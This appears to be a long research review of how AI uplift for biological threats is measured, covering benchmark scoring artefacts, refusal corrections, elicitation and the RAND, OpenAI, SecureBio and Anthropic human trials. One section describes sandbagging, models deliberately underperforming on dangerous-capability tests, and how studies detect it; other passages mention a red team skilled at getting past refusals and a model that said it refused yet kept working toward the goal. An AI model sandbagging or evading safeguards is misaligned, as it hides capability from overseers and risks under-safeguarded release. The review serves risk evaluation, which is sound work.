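| 80% | 41% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 74% | 60% |

With six statements, raising accuracy per statement from 80% to 90% doubles the question score from 26% to 53%. Raising it from 70% to 80% adds only 14 points. With ten statements, the step from 80% to 90% more than triples the score. Someone who saw only the question scores might conclude that the model's virology skill had suddenly jumped.

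The effect appears in real models on Meta's private biology test, which has one set of questions with a single correct option each and another with several. On the single-answer questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% and Meta's own Code World Model 69.5%, a gap of 7 points. On the multiple-answer questions, they scored 42.2% and 28.7%, a gap of 13.5 points. The two sets contain different questions, so the scoring rule may not account for all of the increase in the gap.

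The formula can also convert a VCT score into accuracy per statement. If every question had six statements, GPT-4o's score would correspond to about 76% per statement, o3's to 87% and GPT-5.5's to 90%. The slowdown after o3 is sharper in these figures than in the original scores. All-or-nothing scoring can't have caused it, because in this range it makes later gains look bigger.

In practice the mistakes are not independent, because the statements in a question describe one laboratory situation and a model that misreads it will get several of them wrong. This makes the curve less steep than the table suggests. Testers could show whether the rise is smooth by publishing accuracy per statement next to the usual score.

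The steep curve is only partly an artefact, though. An experiment that depends on six decisions can fail if one of them is wrong. Someone who relied on a model for all six would succeed about twice as often if its accuracy per decision rose from 80% to 90%. Accuracy per statement is the better measure of whether the model's skill changed abruptly, but the question score may better reflect whether its usefulness did.

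### Leaps in expert percentiles

A model's percentile among experts also jumps when many experts have similar scores, because a slight improvement moves the model past many of them at once.

This happened on the VCT. GPT-4.5 scored 28.3% and ranked at the 61st percentile of the virologists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30.8%, only 2.5 points more, and ranked at the 78th. The next 16 percentiles required another 13 points of accuracy, up to o3's 43.8%. Models did overtake most of the virologists within weeks, but this reflects how the experts' scores were distributed more than how much the models improved.

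Percentiles can even reverse the models' order by score. o1 scored 35.4% and ranked at the 89th percentile, o4-mini scored 37.0% and ranked at the 86th, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and ranked at the 81st. This can happen because the percentile depends on how the model does on each expert's own questions. With 36 experts, each accounts for nearly three percentile points, so the eight-point gap between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro represents about three experts.

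(Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score and rank are exactly those of OpenAI's threshold for a strong expert, so the threshold may describe where this model placed rather than how well any expert did.)

### Refusals and false reversals

On World Class Bio, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%, 57.2% and 53.2%, while their ECI values rose from 153.3 to 156.5 to 158.7. The apparent drop at GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused only 4.9%.

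SecureBio gives refusal-corrected scores for the two older models. LatchBio, which makes another biology benchmark, also leaves refusals out of the denominator, reasoning that a model can show its ability only on questions it attempts. But if a model refuses the hardest questions, its corrected score is too high.

Bounds avoid guessing how hard the refused questions were. With corrected score c and refusal rate r:

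- lower bound = c × (1 − r), which counts every refusal as wrong
- upper bound = c × (1 − r) + r, which counts every refusal as right

SecureBio does not say whether GPT-5.5's 53.2% is a corrected score, so the table works out both cases.

| Model | Refused | Corrected score | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 56.2% | 47.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 57.2% | 48.0% | 64.0% |
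| GPT-5.5, if 53.2% is corrected | 4.9% | 53.2% | 50.6% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.5, if 53.2% counts refusals as wrong | 4.9% | 55.9% | 53.2% | 58.1% |

When refusals count as wrong, GPT-5.5 comes first in both cases and the three models' scores rise in the expected order. The reversal still appears in the corrected scores, but in the second case the gap with GPT-5.4 shrinks to about one point. The ranges overlap too much to establish a reversal.

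SecureBio's ranking of GPT-5.5 suggests that the model's 53.2% score counts refusals as wrong. SecureBio calls the score the second highest of all the models it had tested, but names three models with higher corrected scores, the third being GPT-5.2 Pro at 63.2%. That would put GPT-5.5 fourth on corrected scores. If refusals count as wrong, GPT-5.2 Pro drops to about 53.1%, level with GPT-5.5, and "second" makes sense. However, SecureBio may just have worded the sentence loosely.

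The four-point gap is also small, at about four questions on a 96-question test. SecureBio's margins of about one point or less describe how much a score varies between repeated runs, not how much it might vary with a different set of questions. SecureBio's later comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, which would remove the reversal.

Refusals make some scores nearly meaningless. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the human pathogen test. If a hypothetical model answered 10% of the questions and got 70% of those right, its score on the full test could be anywhere from 7% to 97%, depending on how it would have done on the questions it refused. SecureBio fades such points on its charts and adds a warning sign to those most affected by refusals.

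In longer tasks, it isn't clear what counts as a refusal. In SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined, offered a safer alternative, and then carried on until it met part of the original goal. On one task, it said it was refusing in every run and still earned credit. A score corrected for refusals excludes those runs, and counting them as zero understates what a user would have received.

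Even a low refusal rate can change a model's ranking. Reflection AI's model Beam also refused 4.9% of World Class Bio. It ranked eighth of thirteen with 37.9% when refusals counted as wrong, and sixth with 39.8% when they did not.

### Getting a model's best work

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance. A model that could have done better with other instructions, more time or better tools is under-elicited, and its score understates its skill. If testers prepare more carefully for one model than for the next, they can create a jump or a reversal in the scores that doesn't reflect a real difference in skill.

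A trivial formatting problem can lower a model's score. The standard software for SecureBio's multiple-choice tests shows models an answer template that uses a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the sign into their answers, and the software treated those answers as missing even though they were clear. Reflection AI noticed this and removed the sign before scoring. A tester who missed the problem might have reported that these models were bad at virology.

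Scores also depend on the instructions a model is given. Meta tried various system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the question) and kept whichever gave the best score. Its own model did best on the written biology tests with no system prompt. Justen found that asking models to reason step by step made no substantial difference, but the extended reasoning built into o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually helped. Common prompting techniques therefore don't reliably raise scores by much, and a tester can't know in advance which setting will.

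The number of attempts can matter more than either. On the dual-use design task of ABC-Bench, Beam averaged 27.9% and came eleventh of thirteen. When Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each problem, Beam scored 51.6% and came fifth. The average describes what a user gets from one attempt, while the best-of-three score describes what a user gets from three attempts if they can recognise the best answer, which a novice may not be able to do.

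SecureBio uses the same settings for every model, which prevents testers from favouring the newest one and is the right choice for measuring a trend. But the settings may not suit every model equally. GPT-5.5 sometimes lost marks on ABC-Bench through simple slips, such as wrong indentation in a Python script, that a different set-up might have caught. Meta instead tunes for each model, so its results depend on how hard the testers tried. Ideally, testers would publish both a fixed-settings score and a best-effort score.

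A model might also conceal its true capabilities by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that developers might then release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites work by van der Weij and colleagues in which leading models selectively underperformed on tests of dangerous capability while their general performance did not drop. This is a particular problem for this section's method, because such a model would appear in a table like the one above as a rise in the index with little or no rise in virology.

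The slowdown after o3 is consistent with sandbagging, but it is weak evidence, since a flawed answer key or a shift towards coding would produce the same pattern. Sandbagging can sometimes be detected. In the option-order study, researchers told a small model, Llama-3-8B, to do badly, and it mostly chose answers by their position in the list, which shuffling the options reveals. According to the study, a more capable model could imitate the normal spread of answers. In the auditing exercise, one team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions and others as decoys, and a second team had to work out which were which.

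### The case for real steps

Most of the jumps so far are doubtful. The best evidence for real steps comes from a small experiment in Esvelt (2025), *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Esvelt asked whether a model could help someone recognise a biological danger that nobody had yet described publicly.

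Such tests are rare, because the examiner has to know something the model can't have read. Esvelt had a chance to run one in late 2024, shortly before a report on mirror bacteria was published. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and the report concluded that they could be catastrophic. All 43 scientists involved had been sceptical at first, so the conclusion was not obvious.

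Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict what would happen if such a microbe were released. Ten had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two had web search alone. Each answer received a score out of 100 on a rubric based on the report. The model did not help the biologists see the danger. The group with the model averaged 28 and the other group 43, though the difference was not significant. A 2010 magazine article scored 36 on the same rubric.

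Esvelt, who knew the answer, then questioned the models himself while trying not to hint at it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary of that conversation scored 80. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 5 when questioned the same way.

Esvelt uses this to propose four stages. At the first, a model can't reason about the threat even with guidance from someone who knows of it. At the second, it can reason about the threat, but only with that guidance. At the third, it could reveal the threat to an expert who doesn't know of it, and at the fourth, to an unskilled person. Haiku would be at the first stage and Sonnet at the second. Even if a model's test score climbed steadily as it moved from one stage to the next, the range of people able to benefit would change suddenly.

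The evidence for this is thin, as Esvelt says. It comes from a case study of one threat, with two people in the comparison group. Esvelt guided the models himself and can't be sure that he gave both equal help or leaked nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded its own summary as well as Haiku's.

The jump from 5 to 80 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The two models are about seven points apart on the Epoch AI index (ECI), so the score rises by around 11 marks per ECI point, ten times the rate for the VCT. But this rate again comes from only two models, and the scoring is close to all-or-nothing. Haiku's answer stated from the start that the microbes could not survive anywhere. An answer built on that premise loses almost every mark that follows, so this one error could account for most of the gap.

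Esvelt doesn't claim that the stages are sharply divided. Models probably differ by degrees, the stages may vary from threat to threat, and a new model could skip one. A skipped stage would be troubling for early warning. Developers get some notice when a model succeeds only with an informed guide, but they would miss it if one model failed even with guidance and its successor succeeded with an uninformed expert.

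Nobody can simply repeat the test on today's models, because the report is public and the models have probably learned from it. Esvelt suggests that biologists privately worried about a particular danger could question new models under secure conditions. In a cheaper version, one set of models would explore many lines of conversation, and another set, trained to recognise a specific secret threat, would check the transcripts.

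## The first controlled trials, with 2023 models

Esvelt's test on mirror bacteria had only two people in its comparison group, and the classroom exercise he had devised the year before, which started the debate, had no comparison group at all. For that exercise, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) divided people without scientific training on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) into three groups of three or four. Each group spent an hour using several chatbots, including GPT-4, and then reported what it had found about starting a pandemic and how hard it had been to get answers.

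Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training, once someone had credibly identified the agents. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic.

The exercise can't support a conclusion about uplift. The students could use search engines on their own devices, and no group worked with a search engine alone, so nobody knows which findings needed a chatbot. The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. Soice and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the study as a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records. They published it because the results worried them.

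In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a trial with the missing comparison group.

### RAND's attack plans

Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* describes a red-team study, in which researchers played attackers. The 45 participants came from RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and worked in teams of three. The main part of the study had twelve teams. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience.

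Each team wrote a plan for a biological attack in one of four scenarios, where the fictional attacker was a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, or a private military company. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Both language models date from summer 2023.

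Eight judges scored the plans from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). Four specialists in biology judged biological feasibility and four in security judged operational feasibility. They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days. The judge with the lowest score for a plan explained it first, followed by the judge with the highest, and after the discussion everyone scored again. RAND combined the two kinds of score into one:

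viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while a plan with two 3s gets 3.0, so a team couldn't make up for very poor biology with strong logistics.

| Scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

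The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 lower than the teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Neither model had a significant effect by itself. Teams with a model scored 0.75 lower on biology and 0.31 higher on operations, and chance could easily explain both differences too. No plan reached 7, where RAND's "satisfactory" range begins.

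The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario and got the lowest score of the four internet-only teams. Without scenario 4, the teams with a model would have averaged 0.57 points below the internet-only teams instead of 0.22.

RAND also added three teams to scenario 3, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third team was very experienced with language models and skilled at getting past the models' refusals. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams.

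Judging from the chat logs, the model does not seem to deserve the credit for this result. Mouton and colleagues attribute the team's biology score mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. The team also started late, so only four judges scored its plan, and they did not hold the usual discussion. That discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, and with the same deduction this team's plan would have come second. Mouton and colleagues conclude that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

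### How big an effect RAND could have missed

RAND published all twelve scores, so anyone can work out the uncertainty. The variance is 0.34 among the four internet-only teams and 0.99 among the eight with a model, which gives:

standard error = √(0.34 ÷ 4 + 0.99 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.46

With so few teams, a 95% interval extends about 2.24 standard errors either side of the estimate of −0.22, from −1.25 to +0.80. Comparing teams only with others in the same scenario gives a wider interval.

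The data are therefore compatible with a model that makes plans more than a point worse or 0.8 points better. The null result is evidence against only fairly large improvements, such as an average gain of a full point, which on RAND's scale is the difference between a plan with "significant flaws" (3) and one with "multiple flaws" (4).

Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 points, which is slightly optimistic. If the real effect were exactly 1.0, the observed gap would fall short of 1.0 about half the time, and the study would miss the effect. The real effect would have to be about 1.4 points for the study to have the 80% chance of detection that researchers usually aim for.

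They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times the sample. By the same arithmetic, making that gap even borderline significant would take about seventeen times the sample, or some 200 teams. A trial that size would need about 600 people to spend up to 80 hours each planning hypothetical attacks, and is unlikely to get funding.

### OpenAI's trial with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with more participants and shorter tasks. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people chosen at random could use only the internet, and the other 25 could also use GPT-4.

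The students used the ordinary GPT-4, while the experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. OpenAI restricted the research version to vetted experts for security reasons. Neither version could browse the web or run data analysis.

Participants worked alone on the same five tasks, one for each stage that OpenAI distinguishes in creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so the answers did not together form a usable plan. Participants had five hours, but half finished within about three, and only two ran out of time.

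Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the grading rubrics. A specialist graded each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which participants had used GPT-4. A second specialist confirmed the grades.

| Participants | Version of GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research version, few refusals | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | Ordinary version | 0.25 | 0.41 |

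OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and found none of the differences statistically significant. GPT-4 did not make participants faster or more innovative, and they found the tasks just as difficult with it. The gain in completeness may also be partly due to length, because GPT-4 writes long, detailed answers, while people who find a detail online don't always write it down.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy, its threshold for increased concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without, but again the differences were not significant.

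These figures measure the effect of having access to GPT-4, which may be smaller than the effect of using it, because a few people in the GPT-4 groups did not consult it on some questions. Such non-use is realistic, since a wrongdoer might also ignore a useful tool.

### The dispute over multiple comparisons

OpenAI's trial had five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant, which makes up to 50 comparisons. If any p-value below 5% counts as significant, 50 comparisons will produce two or three false positives on average even if the model has no effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

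The drawback is that real effects become much harder to detect. The table shows this for two groups of 25 and the one-sided t-test that OpenAI used, which detects only improvements. Gaps are in standard deviations (SD).

| Comparisons | Threshold for each | Smallest significant gap | Chance of detecting a real gap of 0.5 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.47 SD | 54% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.76 SD | 19% |
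| 50 | 0.1% | 0.92 SD | 8% |

An effect of half a standard deviation is conventionally considered moderate. Even without correcting for multiple comparisons, the trial had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting one. If OpenAI corrected for all 50 comparisons, the trial would have missed such an effect more than 90% of the time.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if that had been the only comparison it tested. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in his newsletter that the correction for multiple comparisons is meant for fishing expeditions, in which a researcher tries many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reports whichever one works. In his view, OpenAI needed only one test because it had one obvious question from the start, which was whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate.

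Marcus supports this by noting that nine out of ten comparisons favoured GPT-4. Among the experts, more people passed the threshold with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which he likens to five coin flips all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 passed, compared with one of the 25 without it.

The correction is defensible because OpenAI measured five outcomes, and researchers who can choose the most favourable one afterwards will often find something significant. A single test would be beyond dispute only if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main outcome in advance. Marcus himself wants a larger follow-up with one preregistered test, which the researchers would commit to before seeing any data.

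His coin-flip argument is also weaker than it sounds, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the more skilled experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group, all five results would tend to favor GPT-4. The comparison of four experts with one is weak evidence too. Five experts passed that task, and if GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group by chance about 17% of the time.

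Even so, Marcus is more convincing on total accuracy. The correction makes sense for a claim about one task, such as that GPT-4 helps with the third stage, but much less sense for the question the whole trial was designed to answer.

OpenAI doesn't really disagree. It warns that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false positives, while in this field a false negative may do more harm, and it interprets its results as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. But the footnote gives no p-value, and it is unclear whether the result covers the experts, the students or both. A single result like this is a good reason to repeat the trial with more people.

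### Weak models, refusals or small samples

There are at least three possible reasons why neither trial reported a significant benefit, and more than one may be true.

The models may have been too weak to help. RAND's chat logs support this, since Mouton and colleagues found no answer in them that gave a team a meaningful advantage over the internet. A team with LLM A said the model "just saves time". A team with LLM B reported that the model's answers needed more and more checking. Another LLM B team was pleased with the information it got but produced the worst plan of the twelve, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to how much a model helped.

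Benchmark results are consistent with this. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored below the average virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the models of summer 2023 were probably weaker.

A capable model can also show little benefit in a trial if participants can find the same information online. OpenAI found more dangerous material online than it had expected. However, the experts' gain of 0.88 suggests that GPT-4 was of some help to people who already knew the subject.

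Refusals are the second possible reason. LLM A declined many detailed questions, which sent its users back to the search engine. But LLM B answered more readily and its teams did worse, which suggests that refusals were not the main obstacle.

OpenAI's trial can't separate the effect of refusals from that of expertise. The experts, who had the version of GPT-4 with few refusals, gained three and a half times as much accuracy as the students. That seems to be better evidence that refusals matter, but the experts also knew far more biology and asked more detailed questions. The difference in refusals is also uncertain. A keyword search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. A second method, in which GPT-4 looked for refusals and technical errors, showed a much smaller contrast, flagging 28 of the students' responses and 17 of the experts'. To separate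 the two effects, OpenAI would have had to assign the experts at random to the two versions of GPT-4.

The third possible reason is that the samples were too small. The calculations above leave little doubt that neither trial could reliably detect a moderate effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a later pilot with OpenAI's o1, also had too few participants for a significant result. But a small trial can miss harm as well as benefit. RAND's estimate was slightly negative, so its data give no particular reason to think that a larger study would have found an improvement.

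As another reason, RAND suggests that planning a biological attack is so hard that every plan was bound to score poorly, in which case a little help may not show in the scores. It cites a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years involved a biological weapon. But the 15 plans scored from 1.25 to 5.24, with the teams that knew little biology near the bottom, so the scale could register large differences in skill.

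The trials were largely inconclusive because their samples were small. Judging from the logs, RAND most likely saw no large effect because the models were weak. Refusals probably limited how much the models helped, but neither trial shows by how much.

### What the critics said

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thinks both organisations overstated their conclusions. RAND studied planning and OpenAI studied access to information, yet RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. The RAND report itself is more careful, and says that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But it also says that attack planning is beyond the models' capability, and twelve plans are too few to establish that.

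Walsh also objects that a single number doesn't show why a plan failed. Mouton and colleagues accept this and propose splitting the two scores into narrower ones. Walsh makes a related complaint about OpenAI's grading, which gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later steps in that part of the task. OpenAI answers that an early failure would prevent success later on. This rule is sensible for judging whether someone would succeed, but it may obscure help with the later steps.

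RAND's decision not to name its models is harder to excuse. Mouton and colleagues explain that they did not want readers to judge a particular product by individual examples. But Walsh points out that the decision stops anyone from comparing the results with those for other models. It is also a serious limitation because nobody can give LLM A and LLM B a general capability score and check whether the more capable one helped more.

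(One of Walsh's criticisms seems to be mistaken. He says that OpenAI tested only one scenario, but its five tasks concerned five different agents. His broader point, that the results may not apply to other scenarios, still holds.)

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the December 2024 review, discusses the two trials alongside the MIT exercise and a trial by Anthropic, which reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without full statistics. It notes that none of RAND's teams had access to a model but not the internet. Results from such a team would be interesting, but they aren't needed to measure uplift.

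More importantly, the review notes that Gryphon Scientific took part in three of the four studies. It wrote OpenAI's tasks and rubrics, and supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants and two of its eight judges. If Gryphon's specialists were mistaken about what makes an attack feasible, the same mistake could affect all three studies. Their results are therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

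The review nevertheless concludes that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. This is surprisingly firm, given that it has just criticised the studies for their small samples and unclear methods. It also reports that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk, although RAND's estimate was a decrease and the significance of Anthropic's result is unclear.

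The review argues more convincingly that none of these studies tested whether a model helps with the steps after gathering information. It calls for research on the link between gathering information and those later steps, and adds that dismissing the risk would be "irresponsible".

### How to read a null result in a planning trial

A non-significant result is hard to interpret without knowing which effects the trial could have detected and which of those would matter. RAND's results make it unlikely that two models from summer 2023, with their safeguards on, raised scores by a full point on average. OpenAI's results suggest that experts gained a little, perhaps one point out of ten. It is unclear whether a gain of that size is dangerous, and OpenAI says nobody yet knows how to set a threshold for danger.

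The average can also be the wrong measure. If a model turned one poor plan in a hundred into a workable one, the average would hardly change, but that plan would be the one to worry about. A trial with a dozen teams would most likely include no such plan.

Neither trial can show whether people gain more from more capable models. Comparing them doesn't help, because they differed in the tasks, the time allowed, the scoring and the participants as well as the model. The later trials of tasks done at a computer used stronger models and found much larger gains, but these two null results gave no basis for predicting those gains or ruling them out.

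## Later trials at a computer

The trials of early 2024 tested models that probably had less practical knowledge of virology than an average virologist. By spring 2025 the best models outscored nearly all the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), so a trial using them was more likely to detect any benefit. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, ran a trial with models from mid-2025.

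### Two groups of novices

The trial had 57 participants in two cohorts. Ten answered written questions over two months. Most of these ten had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, though two had studied computing. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. Most of them did one long coding task each.

The ten people in the written cohort alternated between tasks with models and tasks with the internet alone, so an unusually clever participant raised both averages. But people may use what a model taught them on a later internet-only question, which would make the measured gain too small. In the coding cohort, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one condition. This avoids the carry-over, but with about 15 people per task, chance differences between the groups matter more.

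There were eight task sets. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a question from the VCT, SecureBio's human pathogen and molecular biology tests, or LAB-Bench. They had four hours for a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and six hours for a question from World Class Bio. They had five hours for each of the three ABC-Bench tasks and 13 hours for a long virology design task.

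People in the model condition could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare their answers. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. People outside the model condition had to search with Google's AI summaries switched off.

Participants knew whether they had a model, and those without one may have expected to do badly. Most people in the written cohort worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues reason that this gave them little motive to cheat, but they also had little reason to keep trying when a task was hard. Participants could stop when they felt they were making no progress, and someone without a model may have reached that point sooner. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from lower effort in the internet-only condition.

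### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The body of the paper labels the headline figure of 4.16 an odds ratio and gives the accuracies behind it, about 5% without models and over 17% with them. The arithmetic fits that label:

- odds without models = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053
- odds with models = 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.219
- accuracy with models = 0.219 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 18%

The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was 17% against a baseline of 5%, or about 3.4 times as high, so "4.16 times more accurate" overstates the gain by about a fifth. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. With a 5% baseline, that corresponds to accuracies between 12% and 27%, or 2.4 to 5.3 times the baseline, so even the low end is a large improvement.

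The 5% and 17% are adjusted for variability, which probably explains why 17% is lower than all but one of the raw scores that the paper gives for people with models. The raw scores are easier to interpret:

| Task set | Internet only | With models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
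| Molecular biology | – | 25.3% | 49.2% (best) | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | 60.5% (best) | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 21.1% (best) | – |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

People with models did better than people without them on seven of the eight task sets. On the eighth, ABC-Bench's dual-use task, both groups scored zero. People with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

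On the VCT, novices with models scored more than five times as high as novices without them, but all-or-nothing marking exaggerates the difference. With six independent statements per question, the scores correspond to judging about 61% of statements correctly without models and 81% with them, against 78% for the experts. Models therefore raised novices from slightly better than chance to roughly expert level, which is still a big change. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many corrections each answer needed, which gives credit for partly correct answers, and people with models did better on this measure at every checkpoint.

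The comparison with experts is less even than it looks in the table, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90. Extra time alone was clearly not enough to score well, since novices with only the internet had the same limit and scored 5.1%. But nobody knows what the experts would have scored with more time or with a model.

### Models alone against people using them

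The people using models often did worse than the models would have done alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored nearly twice as much as novices with models. In VCT results published in spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored between 30.8% and 43.8% on the full test, while people who could use all four scored 27.7% in the trial. The trial used only 60 of the test's 322 questions, so the scores aren't exactly comparable. Still, any one of these models would probably have done better alone than the average participant did.

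Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants got less from the models than they could have. In their analysis of participants' notes, those who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Participants tried to verify a model's answer in 83% of cases, and in about half they were unsure which model to believe. Novices who can't tell a good answer from a bad one will sometimes replace a model's right answer with a wrong one, and if the model is right more often than they are, overriding it lowers their scores on average.

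Some of the gap arises because the "best" model is the one that turned out to score highest, and participants could not have known in advance which one that would be. On the human pathogen test, for which the paper gives the average model's score, people with models scored almost exactly the same as the average model.

Humanity's Last Exam is the only set where people with models clearly beat the models alone, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that exchanges with a model help more on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is weak because the trial used only 18 of these questions, so 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers and the best model's score to about four. The researchers also stopped using the set early because a few participants found questions from it posted in full online.

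How the models helped is harder to establish. A language model coded the participants' notes, and a statistical analysis of its codes suggests that access to models raised by 37 percentage points the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error. The interval runs from 6 to 67 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Only 12% of participants rated error-checking as the most useful kind of help, while 35% chose explanations of concepts.

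They were also overconfident. When people with models said they were 100% confident, their average score was about 45%, compared with 35% for people without models. The models improved people's judgement of their own answers, but not enough for anyone to rely on it. Misplaced confidence matters more outside a test, because someone planning real work would build the next step on the mistake.

The claim that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite safeguards also comes from the notes. In the body of the paper, Zhang and colleagues say more carefully that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, which would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it. The percentage matches 69 out of 77, but the trial had only 57 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once. The result still suggests that safeguards were not a major obstacle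 to these tasks, most of which were exam questions rather than openly harmful requests.

The gap between models and their users matters for the claim that people achieve more as models improve. A model's benchmark score can overstate what a novice will achieve with it. Novices could also improve without any change in the models, by learning when to trust them. The trial tested essentially one generation of models, so it can't show whether better models would have widened or narrowed the gap.

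### The task that showed no gain

On the long virology task, novices with models averaged 0.534 and those with only the internet averaged 0.582. The task began with two hours of reading, followed by six parts done in order. The groups did equally well on the first part, the model group did better on the fourth, and the internet-only group did better on the second, third and fifth.

Zhang and colleagues think the reason is that everyone received the published paper on which the task was based. Finding that paper would normally be a large part of the work, and a model would help with the search. Once participants had the paper, they mainly had to read and apply it. The internet-only group scored far higher on this set than on any other in the table, which supports this explanation. One participant in that group also wrote that a model seemed less necessary here than on tasks that required a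 lot of searching.

This doesn't explain why the model group did slightly worse, but chance could. If the 15 or so participants split into groups of seven and eight, the gap would have to exceed about 1.1 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A trial of this size would miss most moderate benefits.

The task had other flaws that affect the comparison between people with models and models working alone. Participants' instructions left out a section worth three of the ten marks in the last part, so the researchers graded people on the other seven. The models working alone had the full instructions but not the paper, and two of the four refused most or all of the prompts. People with models beat the average model on this task, but for these reasons the result is weak evidence that they perform better than models alone. Both groups of people had the same incomplete instructions,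 so the comparison between them is still valid.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic has run several smaller trials and reported them in its system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. Such trials are unusual among developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven companies, lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six. (OpenAI's 2024 trial evidently did not count.)

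In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Two outside companies supplied the participants, whom Anthropic calls novices, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

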